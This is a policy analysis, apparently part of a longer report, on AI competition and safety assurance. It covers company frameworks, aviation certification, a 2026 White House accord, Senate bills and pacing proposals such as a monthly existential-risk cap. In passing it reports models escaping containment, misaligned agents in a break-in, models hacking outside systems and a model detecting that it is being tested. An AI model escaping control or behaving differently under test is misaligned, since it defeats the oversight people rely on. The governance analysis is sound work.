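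Other developers had already made their safeguards conditional on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Even before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a clause in its policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

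That reasoning is sound for some risks but poor for others. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, a second one adds little. But if two models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping their developers' control, the second raises the overall chance from 10 to 19 per cent.

Promises to match rivals also have a weakness, as the payoff table shows. If two companies each promise to be as careful as the other, they keep their promises whether both do the full work or both trim it. Such promises can maintain a high standard but cannot restore one that has slipped.

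Competition has not eliminated assurance. OpenAI suspended some frontier training in August and added costly monitoring, and Anthropic has postponed its next generation of models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive has also put off selling shares to the public until the company can "make confident safety decisions". But it also describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is not clear whether competition was the reason. The companies' own documents are better evidence, since they make some precautions depend on what rivals do. They support a modest version of the erosion argument, in which companies do less than they would if they could count on their rivals to match them.

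### Uniform rules in aviation

Boeing and Airbus compete fiercely, but neither can get an airliner into service sooner by skipping the assurance of its flight controls. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition was pushing the aviation industry to adopt AI carelessly. According to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which published the study, Hunt interviewed experts from across the industry and found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Gupta's *Research summary* (2020) describes the industry's approach as measured, starting with uses that are not critical to safety.

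The companies Hunt studied already worked under strict rules, so his findings do not show how they would have behaved without those rules. The findings do fit Askell and colleagues' explanation of why drug companies have not raced to the bottom, which is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the "bottom" in established industries to a level most people accept.

Competition can still compromise safety where the rules leave room for it. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 in response to Airbus's A320neo. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down unfamiliar features, including MCAS. DO-178C prevented the company from economising on checking the code, but it could still economise on hazard analysis and training.

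Aviation's rules work partly because crashes are impossible to hide. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (Higgins, 2025) reports that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents. Investigators usually publish the cause of a crash, so regulators can change the rules. American manufacturers lobbied for the first federal aviation safety law, passed in 1926, because they thought frightened customers would not fly. Harm from AI is often harder to trace. A poisoner who consulted a chatbot may never mention it, and a model may break out of a test environment without anyone outside the company noticing. Waiting for AI accidents on the scale of aviation's to show which rules are needed would also be unwise.

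Liability is also clearer in aviation. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate the families of passengers killed on an international flight up to a fixed sum, even if it was not at fault. It must also pay damages beyond that sum unless it can prove it was not negligent. Courts have barely begun to decide what an AI developer owes when a user does harm with its model. Askell and colleagues add that a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

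Aviation regulators also benefit from having few manufacturers to oversee. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, so regulators know both well. There are few frontier AI developers too, but once one of them publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can modify the model.

Perhaps the most useful feature of aviation certification for AI is recognition between countries. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet international minimum standards. The American and European regulators also rely on much of each other's certification work, which saves manufacturers from repeating it. A manufacturer gains little by moving to a country with lax rules, because its aircraft would not be accepted elsewhere. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, for example, but in 2025 EASA's director said that European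 approval would take another three to six years. No comparable system exists for frontier models, though access to a large market could give regulators similar leverage over foreign developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. xAI is part of SpaceX, and later reports refer to it as SpaceX. Amazon is not among the six, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House that day.

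The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into systems it should not access.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

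The accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

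According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), a government task force began work in October, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" and asking companies to report incidents. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed dates for the accord's commitments. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House worded the last commitment more softly, saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

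The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that auditors would check compliance with. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. How much the auditors can establish will depend on the access and time each company gives them. The accord specifies who should check a model, but leaves the scope of the audit, the time allowed and the standard a model must meet to the companies, which have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

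A promise without a penalty doesn't change the payoffs in the table. The accord could matter more if courts came to treat it as industry custom, since a company that ignored it would then be easier to sue. The companies might also enforce it among themselves, and Askell and colleagues describe two industries that have tried this. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. The chemical industry had a scheme called Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme is generally considered the more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions. The nuclear companies' mutual insurer also considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums, so a plant pays more for insurance after a poor inspection.

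The accord is closer to Responsible Care at present, because no regulator has the power to act when self-policing fails.

### The bill that the Senate blocked

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026)

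Warner asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. The bill's failure therefore does not show how a majority would have voted. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, made the erosion argument by asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves instead of maximising shareholder value.

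Earlier that month, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about another proposal, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with a senior colleague from each party.

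The power to set standards would change the payoffs more than any other power in these proposals, because standards could cover scope and the bar as well as time. Fines would have to be very large to change the payoffs. Warner's earlier bill of July 2026 set a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a non-compliant model stays available (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have fined companies at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). For a model that stays available for six weeks, the minimum fines come to $4.2 million and $42 million. The gain from trimming, $1.5 billion in the payoff table, is more than 35 times the larger of these.

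### A common rule may be a low one

Companies with the most at stake will try to influence any rule, and they know more about the technology than the people writing the rule. If the rule is no stricter than what companies already do, both companies in the table still earn $2 billion, and customers may be more reassured than they should be.

Even a moderate rule can help, though. Suppose it required half the extra work and prevented half the losses from trimming. Each company would spend $0.5 billion on assurance and expect to lose $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion, leaving a profit of $3 billion. The increase in profit would be half of what the full requirement would bring. An authority can also raise a low standard later, when it has more evidence. Aviation has revised its software standard three times since the early 1980s, but that took about 30 years, and AI developers would make hundreds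 of releases in that time.

A weak federal rule is worse than none if it replaces stricter state laws. Cruz's wish to deal with the state laws therefore matters, since the same provision in a bill could either unify the requirements or lower them.

### Fixed costs and small companies

Much of the cost of assurance does not depend on a company's size. If meeting a requirement cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.07 per cent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a company with $100 million in annual revenue would pay half. Large companies may therefore welcome a rule because it keeps competitors out.

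This matters less for frontier models than for most products. A company that can afford a $500 million training run can probably afford $50 million for assurance, and lawmakers can exempt everyone below a threshold, as the EU does with training compute. But as training methods improve, dangerous models can be trained with less compute and fall below the threshold. Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The drawback is the cost of testing whether a model is covered, but a public body could spare small companies that cost by running the tests itself.

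Having fewer companies might even reduce the danger, since Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes a race riskier. But this is a weak reason to drive companies out of business, because a monopolist would also face less pressure from customers and be harder to regulate.

### Developers outside the rule

Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete for them by regulating less. Rivals never subject to those rules are a more immediate worry. In the PBS News interview *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026), Warner argues that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing its race with China.

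Whether he is right depends on how far ahead American companies are. Suppose the best models outside the rule are six months behind, and the rule delays each American release by 45 days. If companies can assure successive models in parallel, the delay does not accumulate, and the lead shrinks once, to about four and a half months. If the lead were only a month, the same rule would put the outside models about two weeks ahead. The companies could also keep using and improving their new models internally during the 45 days, unless the rule also covered internal use.

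Regulators can also make access to their market conditional on assurance, as they do in aviation. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, and an American law could do the same. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to do the same assurance as its American rivals, so the rule would put neither at a disadvantage in that market.

Uniform requirements work poorly for models with published weights. An authority can forbid companies to host an unassured model or build products on it, which would keep it out of most hospitals and banks. But it cannot stop a criminal from downloading a copy and running it on rented computers abroad. If such models accounted for a fifth of the total risk, perfect compliance by everyone else could remove at most four-fifths of it. That would still be a large reduction, but the rule would cover a smaller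 share of the risk if open models caught up with closed ones.

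## Whether aviation-grade requirements would amount to a pause

If a rule binds every developer equally, none of them gains by cutting its assurance work. A strict enough rule may also stop all of them from releasing anything. Among people who expect any rule modelled on aviation to do this, some oppose such rules for that reason and others support them.

### Delays, bans and pauses

A de facto pause happens when work stops because nobody can meet a requirement, even though no rule orders a halt. In 1976, for example, California allowed new nuclear power plants only if there was a proven, federally approved way to dispose of their waste permanently. The federal government never approved one, and almost fifty years later nobody had built a plant under the law.

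A delay ends on a date that companies can plan for, such as 45 days after a government receives a model. A ban forbids something by name, as the EU's AI Act forbids social scoring. A de facto pause lasts until somebody invents a way to comply or the authority abandons the requirement, so nobody can predict when it will end.

| Measure | When it ends | Can companies keep training new models and using them internally? |
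|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | On a known date | Yes |
| Halt on release | When the authority lifts it | Yes |
| Ban on a kind of AI | When lawmakers repeal it | Depends on the wording |
| De facto pause | When somebody complies or the authority relaxes the requirement | Depends on whether the requirement covers training |

A long delay can resemble a pause at first. If certifying a model took five years, as it can for a new aircraft type, a company that now replaces its model every six weeks would release nothing new for five years. After that, it would again release a model every six weeks, but each would be five years old. In practice, it would probably abandon most of them before they were certified.

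The last column of the table matters for safety because a company that can't meet a requirement covering only releases may go on training more capable models and using them for its own research. A halt on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example. A long halt would eventually slow training too, because companies pay for training partly out of sales, but investors could keep training going for years.

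### The argument that releases would stop

The argument that aviation-grade requirements would halt frontier AI has three premises.

1. "Aviation-grade" means demonstrating that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion hours.
2. No method can demonstrate this for a frontier model.
3. An authority would enforce the requirement on every new frontier model, without waivers.

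If all three are true, releases stop until somebody finds a better method. This holds whatever assurance costs and however much revenue AI companies have, because they can't buy evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

### Two readings of "aviation-grade"

Aviation itself does not meet the definition in the first premise, because DO-178C does not require a demonstrated software failure rate. If the FAA had required one, it could not have approved any modern airliner.

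"Aviation-grade" can mean a demonstrated failure rate or the prescribed rigour in development and verification that aviation authorities accept in practice. These two meanings have very different consequences for AI.

A demonstrated failure rate per hour is ambiguous until someone specifies which hours to count. Assume again that OpenAI's users have 12 billion five-minute conversations a week, or a billion hours in total. A system that just met aviation's figure of one catastrophe per billion hours would then cause one a week on average. By the rule of three, testers would need 36 billion conversations without a catastrophe to demonstrate that figure, which would cost $360 million at a cent each. OpenAI could afford that, but the result would mean little if the model detected that it was being tested or if real users behaved differently from the testers.

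If we instead count the hours that the whole service runs, one catastrophe in a billion hours is one in 114,000 years. Testing for that rate by the same method would take about 2 × 10^17 conversations and cost some 20 times the world's yearly output. So the second premise is true under this stricter count. Under the looser count, testers could reach the target rate, but it would allow far too many catastrophes to be worth reaching.

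Whether aviation-grade requirements would amount to a pause depends on whether they are copied from aviation or written for AI. If lawmakers copied DO-178C's objectives word for word, frontier models would fail, because developers cannot trace a model's parameters to requirements. The result would be a de facto pause caused by objectives designed for a different technology. An authority writing new objectives for AI could choose ones that companies can meet, such as a month of attacks by skilled outsiders, continuous monitoring of internal use and a reviewed safety case. Releases would then resume after a delay.

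| Requirement | Could a narrow product pass? | Could a general-purpose frontier model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| At most one catastrophe in a billion hours of the whole service | Yes, if it has no means of causing one | No |
| DO-178C's objectives as written | The software around the model could, but the model could not | No |
| New objectives written for AI | Probably | Yes, after a delay that depends on the objectives |

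Nobody knows how much safety new objectives for AI would provide. People trust DO-178C largely because aircraft built under it have a good safety record, and no comparable record exists for any list of AI objectives. A supporter of strict rules who wants a very low chance of catastrophe may therefore reject the only version of the rules that companies could meet.

Aviation regulators also apply their requirements to functions rather than technologies. EASA would not accept a frontier model in flight controls today, but an airline may use one to answer customers' emails. In that sense, aviation already has a de facto pause on frontier AI in critical functions, and aircraft can operate without it.

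### Products that might pass

The insurer's claims sorter described earlier could meet the requirements even on the strictest reading, because it can't help anyone make a weapon, however long it runs. So could a model that sends a power company proposed switching orders, if a verified guard rejects the unsafe ones.

These narrow products still depend on a frontier model. If the requirement applies only when a company sells a product, the company can train a general model, keep it in-house and sell only narrow applications of it. If the requirement also applies to training, companies will have no new general models and will have to build narrow products on old ones.

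Selling only narrow products would be a severe restriction, but not a halt. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 uses, the ten most valuable brought in $4 billion of its $10 billion in revenue. Whether that revenue could pay for the next generation of models depends on how many of the ten uses are narrow enough to pass certification.

### Whether anyone would enforce it

Legislators often relax safety rules that companies cannot meet. After a train collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people in 2008, the US Congress required railways to install automatic braking on their main lines by the end of 2015. Most were not ready, and several warned that they would have to stop much of their traffic. Congress gave them at least three more years, and they finished in December 2020. Congress also set a deadline of December 2022 in a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes, after which the FAA could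 not certify new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them.

California's nuclear law lasted much longer, probably in part because it blocked only new plants and the state had other sources of electricity. Enforcing the railway deadline would have stranded commuters within days.

This suggests that the third premise depends on whether a rule covers models already in service. If an authority applied an impossible requirement to existing models, more than a billion people would lose a product they use every week, and the rule would probably not last long. If the requirement covered only new models, most users would notice nothing for months, but companies and their investors would notice at once and lobby hard against it.

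A rule can also achieve much before a legislature relaxes it. The railways installed the brakes, though five years late. But a company that expects a waiver has less reason to work on compliance, and an authority that grants waivers one at a time can use them to reward its friends.

### What held models back in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. If companies run their own final tests during the same 30 days, this access need not delay a release.

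On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

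These events show that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, but not what an aviation-grade requirement would do, because the government had published no standard for the models to meet. A manufacturer that fails a DO-178C objective knows which one it failed and can work on it, whereas a company told only of "national security concerns" may have to negotiate.

The companies' own halts mostly affected training. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was slowing development because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerous in cybersecurity. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. According to Liu, Altman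 said that the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the halt would affect later models. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

In late September OpenAI announced a wider halt, covering training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). OpenAI still kept updating and releasing public models in October.

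Anthropic is postponing its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

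| Halt in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Until the company was satisfied with its fixes |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training its next generation | At least six weeks |

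None of these was a de facto pause, because each affected one company at a time and could end when officials or executives decided that things were safe enough. OpenAI's halts also show that a company can stop training for weeks and still release models it has already trained. A company could also keep training during a halt on release.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* defines pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, but it did not directly ask for pacing.

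The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, called this request narrow and pointed out that the employees had signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. Some people in AI safety felt vindicated by the letter, while others thought it still understated the danger. Signatories could want an immediate halt or only the ability to impose one later, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for a pause.

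### Amodei's proposals

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI regulation be modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Models above a threshold of training compute would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if outside assessment showed an unacceptable risk, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism.

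The proposal specifies no failure rate or list of objectives, so it adopts aviation's institutions without its level of rigour. Amodei defended this partly by arguing that rigid early rules can miss the largest dangers. He wrote that if Anthropic's own framework had a fixed list of requirements, unimportant items could easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work. He also acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then need stricter measures.

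By September, Amodei (2026) wanted development itself to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian countries. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more about alignment from today's models than from those of 2023.

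ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman promptly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to the same report, Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety staff, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

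Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning. A slowdown can protect a leader's position, but it can also let rivals catch up, so the proposal does not obviously serve Anthropic's interests.

A slowdown agreed among companies might also violate antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, and Amodei's plan includes a request to the government for possible waivers. A legal requirement would avoid most of this difficulty because the companies would be complying with a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

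*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that in November Amodei called for legislation that would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. This would close the gap left by requirements that cover only releases, but a standard no company could meet would then stop internal work too. He asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and for a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas. He still called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

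Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. A strict federal requirement would therefore probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### A limit of one per cent a month

A more precise proposal came soon after the employees' letter, from a forecasting group that worries mainly about AI taking over. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four tentative options:

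- The government could order a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- It could require them to use at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities.
- It could let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
- It could cap the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors with access like an employee's.

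AI Futures Project considers a cap on existential risk the best option if a government can carry it out well, because a company could continue at full speed whenever that was safe. Its example is a limit of about 1 per cent per company per month. Existential risk here means roughly the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI, and possibly dies out.

The figure comes from an illustrative scenario in which three companies are at the frontier and AI takes 18 months to advance from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. In that scenario, the chance of an irreversible takeover is 75 per cent at full speed. With the cap, the US could reduce it to about 40 per cent and stay ahead of China.

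Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each has the same risk r, the chance of getting through all 54 without a takeover is (1 − r)^54. Setting this equal to 60 per cent gives

r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) = 0.94 per cent

which rounds to 1 per cent, as AI Futures Project says. The same calculation for a 75 per cent risk gives 2.5 per cent a month, so the cap would require companies to cut their monthly risk by about 60 per cent.

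The 18-month figure is questionable, however, because it assumes the advance happens at full speed, and the cap is supposed to slow it down. A monthly cap alone does not limit the total risk if companies can take longer. If the advance took 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and the limit would have to be 0.57 per cent a month to keep the total at 40 per cent.

AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the FAA's figure. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 per cent a month is roughly 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the FAA's one in a billion. But the FAA's figure applies to one failure condition per hour of flight, while the cap covers everything a company does in each calendar hour. Using Rushby's assumption of 100 such conditions per aircraft, the whole aircraft is allowed one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours, and the ratio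 falls to about 140. Accounting for the difference in harm widens the gap again, because an airliner might carry 200 people, and 8 billion people are 40 million times as many.

If a company had to meet a risk limit of one in a billion per clock hour, its monthly limit would be about one in 1.4 million. No assessor could honestly estimate a frontier company's risk to be that low today. AI Futures Project thinks even 1 per cent might be extremely difficult to achieve once AI is advancing quickly, so this looser limit could also become a de facto pause.

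The choice of assessors could decide the outcome, because the proposal averages their estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's risk at 0.2, 1 and 3 per cent. The average is 1.4 per cent, and the company must slow down or add safeguards. Replacing the assessor who said 3 per cent with one who says 1 per cent lowers the average to 0.7 per cent, and the company may carry on. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies will put pressure on assessors and that a hostile government could abuse such judgments more easily than a rule about computing power. It also notes that METR's risk report, the closest existing example of such an assessment, contains no numerical estimates.

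Foreign competition limits how long a de facto pause could last. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because it learns so much from American models. On that estimate, a pause in the US alone could last about a year before the lead disappeared. The government could then lift the requirement, or China might have adopted a similar one by then.

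### Who has to prove what

Suppose assessors agree that a model's risk lies between 0.01 and 5 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent. The model stays off the market if the developer has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but the developer may release it if the government has to prove that the risk is above the limit. While the science is this uncertain, whether a requirement amounts to a pause may depend more on who has the burden of proof than on the limit.

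Aviation manufacturers have to show that their aircraft are safe, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that AI developers should bear the same burden. With Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, he wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that frontier developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. If they can't, Russell thinks the fault lies with the technology, not the requirement. A strict requirement would give companies a strong reason to invest in designs whose safety they can prove.

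Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control before they build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He cites Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. AI Futures Project's example would allow each company a one per cent chance every month, which is over 3,000 times Compton's limit. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, went further in 2025 and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

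Opponents of licensing reply that a halt would also cause deaths, by delaying AI that could have prevented them. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023 about slowing AI. The objection is serious, and its size can be roughly estimated. Suppose new frontier models would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so that a one-year halt would cause a million deaths. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The halt would then prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 8,000. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by one in 400. People will think even a long halt worthwhile if they put the risk at several per cent, but not if they think it negligible.

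The calculation assumes that the halt lowers the risk. If a developer abroad builds the same system a year later with fewer precautions, the country that halted loses the benefits and still faces the danger. Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones slowed down. He now thinks export controls on chips, better protection of model weights and measures against copying American models can preserve a large enough lead to allow a slowdown, though not a pause.

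Others would tighten the rules in stages. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed adopting safeguards that most people already agree on, learning from experience, and strengthening the safeguards as capabilities grow. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination a month earlier. AI Futures Project would also proceed in stages, but in nearly the opposite order. It would start with the simplest measure, which may be an outright pause, and replace it with more precise ones as the government learns to run them.

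Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless that would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception keeps the commitment from becoming a unilateral pause, but it may apply just when the race is most dangerous.

Graduated limits are much less likely to stop releases by accident, because an authority can see whether companies can meet one level before it sets the next. However, capabilities may grow faster than the rules tighten. If an authority needs a year to move from one level to the next, a company that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine under each. A graduated scheme therefore needs a way to stop quickly, such as a rule that automatically suspends training when a model shows a specified dangerous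 ability. The company would know in advance what triggers the suspension, and the authority could specify what evidence would end it.
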